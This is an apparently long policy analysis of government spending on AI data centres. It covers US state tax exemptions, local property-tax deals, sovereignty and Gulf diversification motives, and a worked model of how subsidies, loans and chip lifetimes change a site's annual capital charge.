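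Forecasts of these costs have been far too low. In May 2025 Georgia expected to waive about $327 million in fiscal 2026. Eight months later it raised the estimate to $2.5 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia's sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). Ohio forecast $136 million for fiscal 2025, but the exemption cost nearly $1.6 billion in 2025.

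When Texas introduced its exemption in 2013, analysts predicted "no significant fiscal impact". The prediction was reasonable at first, as the exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022 (Cobler and Mahajan, *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*, 2026). The annual cost passed $150 million in 2023. By July 2026 the state was projecting a cost of $3.3 billion for the two-year budget covering 2028 and 2029 (Texas Senate Committee on Finance, *Minutes*, 2026).

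The forecasts were wrong partly because they relied on past spending. Ohio's, for example, did not account for the AI boom, which made individual data centres much larger as well as more numerous. The exemptions also have no budget limit. A grant programme stops when its money runs out, but any company that meets the conditions can claim an exemption. Texas expects to approve about ten more data centres a month.

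Some states also keep poor records. Pennsylvania used to collect the tax and refund it, but in 2021 it began waiving the tax at the time of purchase without tracking the amount, according to Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026). Without refund claims to add up, officials can only estimate how much tax the state has forgone.

Even the latest Texas forecasts look too low. In 2025 the comptroller's office predicted that the exemption would cost nearly $1.8 billion a year by fiscal 2030. That implies about $29 billion of exempt purchases, less than the cost of the servers for one gigawatt of capacity. Meta's El Paso campus alone could account for the whole amount if it qualified and bought its servers in a single year. The office's chief revenue estimator told senators in July that the next estimate would be "significantly higher".

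### Local property-tax deals

Cities and counties offer separate relief from property tax, which owners pay every year on the value of their land, buildings and sometimes equipment. They typically agree to waive some or all of the tax for a fixed period, which can last 15 years in Ohio, according to Signal Ohio.

Apple received $214 million in incentives for a data centre in Iowa in 2017, mostly from the city of Waukee, which gave up future tax on a campus that did not yet exist. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), a group that campaigns against corporate power, says this would fund the city's police department for 30 years. The comparison is misleading, because Waukee did not have $214 million to spend on police.

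Suppose a field yields $100,000 a year in property tax, and a data centre on the same land would yield $10 million. If the city waives 70% of the new tax, it still collects $3 million, 30 times what it had before. The deal is good if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but if it would have come anyway, the city loses $7 million a year.

In Oregon, data centres owned by Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta received $616 million in property-tax relief between 2016 and 2025, according to research by the watchdog Good Jobs First that AutoInformed republished.

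### What the public can find out

Good Jobs First found that 14 states did not disclose how much revenue they lost to data-centre tax breaks, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). The group says most of these omissions break the accounting standards for state and local governments. Indiana, one of the 14, has since disclosed losses of $655 million up to 2025. Amazon received more than 83% of the benefit in 2025.

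In an earlier count, Good Jobs First found that only 11 of the 36 states with dedicated data-centre subsidies named the companies that benefited, according to Governing. Developers often use code names, subsidiaries and non-disclosure agreements. Virginia's law forbids officials from publishing figures that could identify a company, but five companies received 82% of the benefit there in 2023, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a research group in the state.

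Louisiana has not disclosed how much tax relief it is giving Meta for its Hyperion data centre, according to Business Report's *State subsidies for data centers are often concealed*. The sum could be very large, because each percentage point of sales tax on the $65 billion of servers that would fill Hyperion's first two gigawatts comes to $650 million.

Good Jobs First wants states to pause new subsidies, so it is not neutral, but its case for disclosure is strong. A state that does not know what its neighbours offered cannot tell whether it is paying too much. Publishing the total value of each company's tax break would reveal roughly how much equipment the company bought, which is a commercial secret, but delaying publication by a year or two would make the information much less useful to competitors.

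### The industry's reply

The industry argues that data centres make up for the lost sales tax through local taxes, jobs and other economic activity. Its best example is Loudoun County in Virginia, where data centres provide 40% of tax revenue, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*. But Loudoun is unusual. Virginia's legislative auditor found that data centres provided between 1% and 31% of local revenue in the five established markets it studied, the Fredericksburg Free Press reported.

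A study estimated that data centres in Texas would generate $5.1 billion a year in local tax revenue by 2028, while keeping billions more through tax breaks (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue*). A city can therefore gain substantial revenue from a data centre even if the state loses money on it.

Virginia's figures show a similar split between state and local governments. The state's economic development agency estimated that investments in fiscal 2024 and 2025 would produce $5.3 billion in state and local revenue over five years, compared with $3.2 billion in waived sales tax. That is about $1.70 for each dollar of relief. But $3.6 billion of the revenue goes to local governments and only $1.7 billion to the state, so the state probably loses money on the exemption unless it takes a share of the local gains.

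The agency's calculation leaves out any property-tax relief that local governments gave the same companies, so it understates the cost. It also attributes all the revenue from these data centres to the exemption, including revenue from those that companies would have built in Virginia anyway.

Georgia's official evaluation was less favourable. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts (2025) estimated that the tax relief cost the state $474.2 million and generated $41.5 million in state tax, mostly from construction. The state therefore recovered about nine cents of each dollar, excluding local revenue.

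Jobs do little to make up for the lost tax revenue. Companies using Virginia's exemption added 1,610 jobs in fiscal 2025 and avoided $1.94 billion in tax. The agency estimates that data centres support many more jobs elsewhere in the economy, but its revenue figures already include the taxes those workers pay.

### Why states compete

Suppose a company plans a data centre with $10 billion of equipment and slightly prefers State A to State B. Both states charge 6% sales tax, and the data centre would pay $300 million in other taxes. If neither state offers an exemption, the company builds in State A, which collects $900 million, and State B collects nothing.

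State B can do better by waiving its sales tax. The company would then save $600 million by moving there, and State B would collect $300 million. State A's best response is to waive its sales tax too, because collecting $300 million is better than collecting nothing. The company then builds in State A, as it had planned, but pays $600 million less.

The two states have together lost $600 million without gaining a data centre. Over many projects, some better suited to State A and others to State B, both would be better off if they agreed not to offer exemptions. But each could win extra projects by breaking the agreement. The country as a whole gains only if the exemptions lead to data centres that would otherwise not have been built, or would have been built abroad.

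States face pressure to keep their tax exemptions for data centres. When Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, paused his state's exemption in May 2026, business groups and labour unions warned that investment would go to other states. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Texas senators that fully repealing Texas's exemption could end the state's rise as the top market for data-centre construction.

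This threat is weaker if other states are cutting their exemptions too. In June 2026 about two dozen of the 38 states were considering cuts, according to Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026). In 2021 and 2022, 44 of the 45 data-centre bills introduced in the states offered incentives, according to PBS Wisconsin. In 2026 only 61 of 262 bills dealt with incentives, and some of those sought to reduce them.

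### Which states changed course in 2026

| State | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Washington | Ended the exemption for replacement equipment on 1 July; kept it for new data centres |
| Arizona | Suspended its exemption for three years |
| Ohio | Paused the exemption for new applicants |
| Virginia | Kept the exemption but introduced a tax on data centres' electricity use |
| Pennsylvania | Kept the exemption after a repeal attempt failed to reach the governor |
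| Texas | Kept the exemption; a senator has filed a repeal bill |

Cost was the most common reason for these changes. DeWine cited the growing use of Ohio's exemption and a new legislative inquiry into data centres, but he still supports the industry and considers its investment worthwhile. In Texas, Joan Huffman, who chairs the Senate's finance committee and voted for the exemption in 2013, called the loss of revenue "unsustainable". She filed a bill to repeal the exemption on 10 November, according to KRIS 6 News' *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott has also promised to work for repeal, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Texas lawmakers meet in January 2027. Elsewhere, residents' complaints about electricity prices and large developments near their homes added to the pressure.

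Virginia's dispute was the longest. The state Senate wanted to end the exemption from 2027, and lawmakers could not agree, so they finished their regular session without a budget. They eventually compromised on the country's first statewide tax on data centres' electricity use, according to Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*.

Ohio's exemption could remain expensive during the pause even if no new company qualifies, because data centres that already have it can presumably keep using it when they replace their servers.

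Washington State chose to tax replacement equipment in data centres, which the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year. This is a clever place to start because companies cannot easily move existing data centres to avoid the tax. But developers will consider future replacement costs when they choose where to build next, and may trust a state's promises less. Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the remaining exemption for new data centres as well, which would raise more than $25 million a year, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*.

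## Why governments pay for computing capacity

American states give up tax revenue mainly to stop data centres going to other states. National governments want computing capacity that no foreign power can switch off, income to replace oil revenue, affordable chips for researchers and small companies, or a lead over China. Most governments have several of these motives, but each motive justifies a different kind of spending.

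### Sovereignty

The French presidency has written that "France continues to strengthen its strategic autonomy with three major supercomputers", in a document that CNAS quotes. The argument behind such statements runs roughly as follows:

1. A foreign government or company could cut off the computing capacity a country relies on.
2. Capacity at home would prevent that.
3. Private companies will not build enough of it without public money.
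4. So the state should pay for it.

The risk of a cut-off became much more credible on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order forced the company to disable both models for every customer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. Foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

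However, the order cut off access to models, not to computing capacity. A French company with its own data centre would still have lost access to Fable 5 when everyone else did, including users in the United States.

The reply is that a company with its own chips can fall back on an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can use them. A company without chips has to rent them, quite possibly from an American cloud provider. The fallback is weaker than the leading American models, though. In July 2026 British and American government testers had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A country that had to defend its networks with Kimi K3 would be at a disadvantage but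 would still have some defence.

### What each government could switch off

Computing capacity at home may not prevent a cut-off if a state owns the data centre but relies on American chips and an American company to run it. Abu Dhabi's government AI cloud is close to this arrangement, since a government department owns it, Oracle operates it and Nvidia supplies the chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment.

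| Part | What the host government could do | What the US government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Cut the power or take over the site | Very little |
| Chips already installed | Keep them running, if it has the engineers | Probably little |
| Replacement chips | Look for another supplier | Refuse export licences |
| Operator's software and support | Order local staff to stay, but not update the software | Order the company to stop its service |
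| Stored data and queries | Demand them under its own law | Demand them from the operator under American law |
| Closed American models | Nothing | Cut them off within hours |
| Open-weight models | Run its own copy | Nothing about copies the host already has |

If the two governments fell out and the American operator left, the host would still have a building, electricity and working chips. With its own engineers and software, it could keep the site running for several years, until the chips wore out. Domestic capacity therefore makes the loss of computing gradual rather than sudden. This benefit depends much more on who can run the site than on who owns it, because a government can seize a privately owned data centre on its territory but would still need the expertise to operate it.

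Keeping servers inside a country does even less to keep data secret. Under the American CLOUD Act, US authorities can demand records from an American operator wherever the server is, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. Those records can include the questions a ministry puts to an AI system, which may reveal the crises it is preparing for. Deloitte, which helped to set up Abu Dhabi's cloud, promoted it as a way of keeping sensitive government data inside the emirate, but data kept there can still be within reach of an American court. France's military agreement with the AI company Mistral addresses this problem by requiring all AI operations to run on nationally controlled infrastructure.

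Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, researchers linked to the Oxford Internet Institute, usefully separate these questions in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"). They ask how much computing capacity is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and who makes the chips. The data centre in the example is on domestic territory and has a domestic owner, but its chips are foreign. The three questions do not cover the problem of a foreign company operating a data centre for a domestic owner.

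The same team found that only 32 countries have specialised AI data centres and that American companies run 87 AI hubs worldwide, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. These numbers don't measure publicly owned capacity. The team counted "public cloud" services, commercial services that any customer can rent, and ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* confirms that the team looked at cloud providers. A state supercomputer such as Germany's JUPITER is a different kind of facility, so a country could be missing from the 32 and still own a large machine.

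The state-backed projects in CNAS's index depend heavily on American suppliers. Nvidia provides the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects, and probably more, because the chips used in some projects are undisclosed. More than three-fifths of all projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so about half of all projects have a known American partner.

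The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% after the index first came out in April 2026. Governments may be relying less on foreign companies, or they may be disclosing less.

CNAS concludes that national data centres only move a country's dependence "from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". Even Adastra, one of the three supercomputers in the French document, has a new section with 112 chips from AMD in a machine from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, both American companies.

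### How much sovereignty is worth buying

Dependence on American chips limits how much it makes sense to spend on sovereignty, though some spending is still worthwhile. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country can run existing models for its government and critical services for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips of the kind used to train the most advanced models costs $3–5 billion, and the owner has to keep reinvesting to stay near the frontier.

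At Foxconn's price, $200 million buys about four megawatts of complete capacity. Sovereignty is therefore a good reason to fund a small, well-protected site with local engineers, but not a gigawatt campus that mostly serves foreign tenants.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raises a different objection, that a country not at the frontier may gain more from adopting AI quickly than from controlling it. This matters most if a government makes its ministries wait for a domestic system when a better foreign one is already available. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", or using several suppliers and common technical standards so that a country can change provider if one proves unreliable.

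Supporters of sovereign capacity can point to satellite navigation. Europe, though a US ally, built its own system, Galileo, because the United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. But while a ship can still find its position with a slightly less accurate signal, a slightly weaker AI model may fail to stop an attacker who has a better one. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore call a trailing national capability "a floor, not parity".

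Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes Nvidia as a main driver and beneficiary of the term "AI sovereignty", which took off around the time the company launched its own sovereignty programme in February 2024. Nvidia's commercial interest doesn't refute the argument that independence requires more chips, but governments should be a little suspicious when a company that sells them makes it.

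### Diversification in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia has had an official plan to reduce its dependence on oil, Vision 2030, since 2016, and the UAE has similar aims. Applied to data centres, the argument is:

1. Income from oil and gas will eventually fall.
2. The Gulf states have plenty of energy and capital, which data centres need.
3. Data centres at home can turn these into a lasting income.
4. So the state should invest in them.

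Few people dispute that oil income will eventually fall, though the date is uncertain. The energy argument for Gulf data centres is weaker than it looks, because electricity makes up only about 6% of a site's yearly cost, while servers make up more than three-quarters. A Gulf state that sells computing time is therefore mostly charging for the use of American chips, and only a little for its own energy.

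Speed is a bigger advantage. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to give a data centre priority. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries for the Carnegie Endowment report *The Compute Coalition*. Before allowing for the war with Iran, they found that the data centre would be worth about 3.5% more in the UAE than in the United States. If a long war delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs, it would be worth 7.8% less than in the United States. They stress that these figures are uncertain.

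**Jobs.** Data centres employ few people for their cost. Companies using Virginia's tax exemption added roughly one job for every $20 million of equipment they bought in fiscal 2025. At that rate the $30 billion Stargate UAE would create about 1,500 permanent jobs. Construction needs more workers, but only for a few years.

The servers in a data centre last about six years, whereas an oil field can produce for decades. At today's prices, the owner of a one-gigawatt site has to set aside more than $5 billion a year to replace them. Much of the site's apparent income therefore only recovers money the owner has already spent.

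The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* responds to doubts about the region by noting that sovereign wealth funds have "generational time horizons" and will not panic over a missile strike. A long horizon helps with the building, which can last 40 years, but not with chips that fail to earn back their cost in six, because the owner has to decide by year seven whether to replace them.

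Nvidia takes its profit when it sells the chips, and who profits after that depends on who owns them. On Epoch AI's ratios, a Gulf company that rented data centres to American tenants would collect about $1.8 billion a year per gigawatt, most of which would pay back the cost of construction. If it buys the chips itself, it can earn much more, but it also takes the loss if prices for computing time fall. In the model in *The Compute Coalition*, 5% more revenue makes a data centre about 8.5% more valuable, and a fall in revenue presumably reduces its value to a similar degree.

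A more basic problem with the argument is that a state doesn't need data centres at home to earn money from AI. It can buy shares in foreign companies, as MGX already does with most of its capital. Such shares would also diversify its income better, because data centres in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh face the same missiles and regional crises as the oil industry. Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* reports that extra protection and backup power should raise the capital cost of new Gulf data centres by 15–20%.

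The best reply is that hosting computing capacity gives a state political leverage, because it can tax the capacity, inspect it and bargain with the companies that have sunk money into it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's capacity could give a country or group of countries some of the leverage that oil exporters have. But oil exporters gain leverage by acting together, and *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that the UAE and Saudi Arabia are building competing data centres instead of bargaining jointly with American suppliers. This competition lets customers who dislike one country's terms turn to the other.

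### Market failure in the EU and South Korea

The EU and South Korea also pay for computing capacity because they think the market leaves some useful work undone:

1. Universities and small companies cannot afford the computing capacity they need.
2. Some of their work benefits people who never pay for it, so private investors spend too little on it.
3. So the state should provide capacity for them.

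The high price of computing capacity is not in itself a market failure. Small companies also cannot afford offices in central Paris, and most people do not think the state should build offices for them. When chips are scarce, the price is high mainly because other customers are willing to pay more.

The argument therefore depends on the wider benefits. These are easy to see when a university publishes a new method that anyone can use, since it cannot charge everyone who gains, but less obvious when a start-up keeps its model secret and sells access to it. Investors can expect to share in that revenue, so they have a reason to pay for the chips.

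AI start-ups also train skilled workers who later move to other companies, and they put pressure on larger rivals to lower their prices. Start-ups that make medical devices or batteries do the same, so these benefits may justify supporting new companies in general, but they are not a specific reason for governments to buy chips.

### Capacity or vouchers?

Even where the wider benefits are large, the state does not have to own or build anything. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, contrasts public supercomputers with vouchers that help users buy computing time from commercial providers, as India offers under its IndiaAI mission. NAIRR, a US pilot programme for researchers, combines federal supercomputers with cloud credits that companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia donate, according to Lawfare.

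Vouchers protect the government from some expensive mistakes. If the rental price of chips halves after two years, the same annual voucher budget buys twice as much computing time, whereas a government that bought its own chips still has the old ones. And if researchers need less than officials expected, the government doesn't pay for the vouchers they leave unspent.

Each chip the South Korean government allocated in 2026 costs around $2 an hour if it is always in use. Because the chips were often idle, each hour of use cost about $8 in March and about $4 by September. If commercial clouds charged less than that for the same hour of use, vouchers for those clouds would have been cheaper.

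But renting chips does not guarantee that researchers use them. The chips that the South Korean government rents from private clouds were used even less than the ones it bought, presumably because researchers can reserve rented chips and leave them idle too. Vouchers save money only if users pay for what they use and have a reason not to waste capacity.

Vouchers also work badly in a shortage. If every chip is already in use, they add buyers without adding chips, so prices rise and much of the benefit goes to the cloud companies. Buying chips for researchers guarantees that researchers get some, though it may leave fewer for other customers.

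*Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) offers the closest thing to evidence on how credits and allocated infrastructure affect science. It compares research papers by how their authors got computing capacity. Papers whose authors received credits were no more likely to use AI and were less likely to use open-weight models. Papers whose authors received time on allocated infrastructure were more likely to use AI and more likely to use open-weight models. These are only associations, and a researcher who applies for time on a public supercomputer may already prefer open models, which are the ones that can run there.

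If the effect is real, the restrictions on the credits may matter more than the credits themselves. A company that donates credits has a strong incentive to steer researchers towards its own products. A government could avoid this by issuing vouchers that researchers can spend with any provider, including those that host open-weight models. Much of the money would probably still go to American cloud providers, which would not help a government that also wants sovereignty.

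The EU's gigafactory purchases fall somewhere in between. For users, the free computing time works like a voucher that is valid at only a few sites. But the purchases can help finance new capacity, whereas banks would lend little against vouchers that researchers might spend elsewhere.

### Strategic competition with China

In the United States the most common national argument is about security:

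1. AI will have a large effect on military and economic power.
2. The country with the most computing capacity is likely to lead in AI.
3. It would be dangerous for the United States if China led.
4. So the government should help to build American data centres.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues fear that authoritarian governments with the best AI would use it for repression at home and military dominance abroad. They also argue that governments can change computing capacity faster than any other part of AI, because training a generation of researchers takes much longer than building a data centre.

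The link between computing capacity and leadership in AI is too weak to support this argument fully. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, roughly five times China's 14%. Yet Woodward and Rogoyski report that the gap between the two countries' best models narrowed significantly over the following year. More chips clearly help, since the leading models are still American.

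Even if all three premises are true, they establish only that it matters whether data centres exist, not that taxpayers should pay for them. Hyperscalers are already building on an enormous scale, and subsidising a data centre they would have built anyway adds nothing to the American lead.

State tax relief is even harder to justify on security grounds, because moving a data centre from Ohio to Texas does not change the balance of computing capacity between the US and China.

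Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept this point, although they strongly want democracies to stay ahead. They advise governments to concentrate on faster permits and grid connections rather than "spend scarce public funds on a lucrative industry". They make an exception for equipment such as transformers and turbines, where public support could be worthwhile if a lack of investment is limiting production. By their figures, China will make only 1–2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026 but generates almost two and a half times as much electricity. America's disadvantage is in electricity, so the federal loans to utilities fit the security argument much better than a tax break on servers does.

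The security argument also clashes with other countries' wish for sovereignty. *The Compute Coalition* recommends that Washington lead a group of democracies and "bind the free world into the U.S. technology ecosystem". The White House's National Security Strategy also says that "the United States must work with our treaty allies and partners", though that passage is about economic power in general. But Paris and Madrid are paying to reduce their dependence on American technology, which is an asset to Washington. The order to Anthropic in June will have made them keener to reduce it.

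A close race may also make AI less safe. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that the closer the race is, the more pressure democracies will feel "to cut corners on safety". They don't blame subsidies for this pressure, and their solution is for democracies to gain a clear lead over their rivals rather than for the whole world to build faster.

A subsidy that does only the first of these is hard to design. China set up a chip fund of up to $47.5 billion in 2024 and could respond to American spending by spending more itself. Both countries would then have more computing capacity, but the race would be as close as before and the temptation to skip a safety test would be as strong.

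## How public money changes the cost of an AI data centre

Government support lowers the revenue a data centre needs, whatever the government's aim. Real sites are hard to compare because their contracts are mostly secret, so this section uses a hypothetical one. Its building and power equipment cost $1 billion and last 20 years, and its chips and servers cost $3 billion and last five. At Foxconn's price, the site would have about 85 megawatts of capacity.

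### What the site has to earn

The capital charge is the level yearly payment that recovers an asset's price and earns the owner's required return. It works like the payment on a mortgage:

capital charge = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

K is the purchase price, r is the cost of capital and n is the asset's life in years. At a 10% cost of capital, the formula gives an annual cost of 11.7% of the price for an asset that lasts 20 years and 26.4% for one that lasts five. The building therefore costs $117 million a year and the chips $791 million, for a total of about $909 million. Electricity, staff and repairs are additional costs.

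A government can reduce K, for example with a tax exemption, or it can reduce r by supplying cheap capital or making private capital cheaper. Reducing r lowers the charge on chips less than the charge on most infrastructure, because the owner gets the money back quickly. If the cost of capital falls from 10% to 7%, the charge falls by 20% for the building but by less than 8% for the chips.

### Each form of support, applied to the same site

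If the state pays for the whole site and accepts a 7% return, the charge falls by 9%, to $826 million.

A state that owns a small part of the company has far less effect. South Korea's equity in KOACC is under 5% of the project's cost. If a state put up 5% of the money for the invented site and accepted a 7% return where private shareholders wanted 14%, the average cost of capital would fall from 10% to 9.65%, and the charge would fall by about 1%.

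A cheap loan to the site works the same way. White & Case estimates that private credit funds charge 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than banks do for ordinary construction loans. If a public bank lent half the money at two percentage points less than a private fund, the cost of capital would fall to 9% and the charge to $881 million, a saving of 3%.

The effect of tax relief is simpler to work out. A 6% sales tax on $3 billion of chips is $180 million, and the owner would have to earn $47 million a year to recover that over five years at 10%. An exemption therefore reduces what the owner has to earn by about 5%.

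Immediate deduction is worth less. The standard American five-year schedule lets a company deduct 20% of the price in the first year, 32% in the second, and the rest over the following four. At a 10% discount rate, those deductions are worth about 85 cents today for each dollar spent, compared with a full dollar if deducted immediately. At a 21% tax rate, the 15-cent difference saves the company about three cents per dollar spent. On $3 billion of chips, the saving is $94 million, equivalent to $25 million a year.

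South Korea's tax credit is much more generous than either. A 15% credit on the whole $4 billion would cut the charge by 15%, or $136 million a year, if the owner owed enough tax to use the full credit.

An advance purchase lets the owner replace some equity with cheaper debt. Say the owner would normally fund half the site with debt at 6% and half with equity at 14%, for an average of 10%. The government then promises to buy computing time, and lenders agree to fund 70% of the site. The average falls to 8.4%, and the charge falls by 5% to $864 million.

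With a guarantee, lenders can rely on the government's credit instead of assessing the site. If they funded 80% at 5.5%, the cost of capital would be 7.2% and the charge $831 million. The interest rate probably could not go much lower, since Egan reported in August 2026 that yields on 30-year US government bonds were at their highest in nearly two decades. Most of the benefit of a guarantee therefore comes from the extra borrowing.

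| Change | Effect on the yearly charge | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 15% tax credit on the whole site | −$136 million | −15% |
| State pays for everything and accepts 7% | −$83 million | −9% |
| Guarantee, with 80% debt at 5.5% | −$77 million | −9% |
| Exemption from 6% sales tax on chips | −$47 million | −5% |
| Purchase commitment, with debt up from 50% to 70% | −$45 million | −5% |
| Public loan for half the cost, two points cheaper | −$28 million | −3% |
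| Immediate deduction for chips | −$25 million | −3% |
| Chips last four years instead of five | +$155 million | +17% |

### Does more debt really make a site cheaper?

The figures for the purchase commitment and the guarantee assume that shareholders still accept a 14% return after the company has borrowed more. There is strong reason to doubt this. In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that, in a market without taxes or bankruptcy costs, the mix of debt and equity does not affect a project's cost of capital. The site's income is equally risky however investors divide it. If lenders have first claim on more of that income, the shareholders' portion becomes riskier, so they require a higher return.

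In the example, equity investors would ask for a 19.3% return. With 70% debt at 6% and 30% equity at 19.3%, the average cost of capital is 10% again, and the whole $45 million saving disappears.

A purchase commitment does lower the cost of capital somewhat, because it shifts part of the risk that nobody will rent the chips to taxpayers, who may end up paying for computing time they don't need. But for the cost of capital to fall all the way to 8.4%, the commitment would have to make the entire site safe enough for investors to accept a return 1.6 percentage points lower on every dollar. A contract for the site's whole output might do that, but a contract for a fifth of it, which is roughly what the EU is offering, almost certainly would not.

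The EU's tender promises bidders "exceptional revenue predictability", a phrase Open Future highlighted. The public payments at Sines would be €80 million a year for five years. That would repay a 7% loan of about €330 million, roughly a fifth of the site's cost, but only if none of the money went on electricity or staff.

The extra $800 million of debt would also reduce the owner's tax a little, because companies can usually deduct interest, but not dividends, from their taxable profit. Interest on that debt would be $48 million in the first year, and deducting it would save about $10 million at a 21% tax rate. The saving shrinks as the owner repays the debt.

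The last exception probably matters most. Modigliani and Miller assumed that investors will fund anything at some price, but a bank may refuse to lend to a new developer with no customers. If the bank lends only because of a public contract, a calculated saving of 5% understates the contract's effect, because the site would not have been built without it.

The guarantee is open to the same objection, since most of its 9% saving is a cost that taxpayers now carry.

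### Why a cheap loan to a utility may never reach the site

If the utility that supplies the site borrows $1 billion from the government at one percentage point below the market rate, it saves about $10 million in the first year. The regulator may be slow to pass this saving on, as in Georgia and Alabama, and when it does, all the utility's customers share it. A site that buys 5% of the utility's power would get about $500,000 a year, or 0.05% of its capital charge.

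The site would benefit more from a special contract that passed on the full saving from equipment built only for it. But on Epoch AI's figures, even free electricity would save only about $50 million a year, roughly as much as the sales-tax exemption.

Getting power sooner can be worth much more than getting it cheaply. If the chips are installed but the grid connection is late, each month of delay costs $76 million in capital charges, which is more than a year's electricity bill.

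*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) values the delay by what the chips could have earned elsewhere. It multiplies the number of idle chips by the hours they are idle and by the rental price, assumed to be $2.40 an hour for Nvidia's H100, so leaving 10,000 H100s idle loses about $17.5 million a month. An owner who waits to order the chips until the power is ready loses far less. At the invented site, an empty building costs only about $10 million a month.

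So a federal loan could help a data centre a great deal if it got a power line built six months sooner. But only the time saved because of the loan should count as its benefit, and a utility that can borrow from banks might have built the line just as fast without it.

### Two commercial risks

If the chips last four years instead of five, the charge rises from $909 million to $1.06 billion. That 17% increase is more than any form of support in the table can save.

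Idle chips raise the cost of each hour sold even more. If the owner expects to sell 80% of the available hours but sells only 60%, the same capital charge is spread over three-quarters as many hours, so the capital cost of each hour sold rises by a third. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a study of what it costs to run AI models, uses the same rule and estimates that a chip costs $0.78 an hour when it is always in use and $1.11 at 70% use. That estimate spreads the price of the chip over three years and includes no return on the money invested. A 10% return would raise the hardware part of the cost by about a fifth.

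If the chips lasted four years and the owner sold 60% of the hours, each hour would cost 56% more than planned. State funding at 7% would reduce that overrun only to 44%. Short chip life and low sales are also likely to occur together, because weak demand leaves chips idle and gives owners less reason to keep old ones running.

### How long do chips last?

Companies and investors disagree about the five-year life assumed in the example. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers while Meta lengthened its own estimate, according to the National Law Review. The investor Michael Burry argued that the figure should be two to three years, and Nvidia replied that its customers use four to six. The charge on the invented site would be $1.32 billion with a three-year life, 46% more than with five years, and $806 million with a six-year life, 11% less. The difference between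 these two charges is larger than the combined effect of all the American tax breaks.

Fortune (2026) reported an argument, on Burry's side of the dispute, that a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. This is a good test of whether the chip was worth buying, but a poor test of when it stops being useful, because an owner who has already paid for a chip will keep renting it out as long as the rent covers electricity and staff.

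So far the rental market supports the longer estimates. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found in spring 2026 that owners were renewing H100 contracts at the same price customers had agreed to two or three years earlier. *Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that CoreWeave, an American company that buys chips and rents them out, has renewed a contract for the older A100 for another three years.

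But both renewals happened during a shortage. SemiAnalysis points out that higher rents lengthen a chip's useful life, so the same chips could become uneconomic much sooner if the shortage ended.

### What do they earn?

The capital charge assumes the same income every year, but chips usually earn less as they age. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked the prices that cloud companies post. The median for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, or about 22% a year, although the mix of listings also changed. If the invented site's chip income fell by 20% a year, it would need to earn about $1.25 billion in its first year, over a third more than the capital charge.

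H100 rental prices have risen instead. A one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. By mid-October, a separate index of actual transactions was at $2.74, while the typical advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)).

Data centres look very profitable at short-term prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimated that a data centre pays for itself in about a year at on-demand prices. The Chinese financial site 中财网 put the figure at nine months for the chips alone, after one index showed the rent for Nvidia's B200 rising from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months (*AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期*, 2026). If $3 billion of chips paid for themselves in nine months, they would bring in $4 billion a year, and a saving of $47 million would equal only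 about 1.2% of that.

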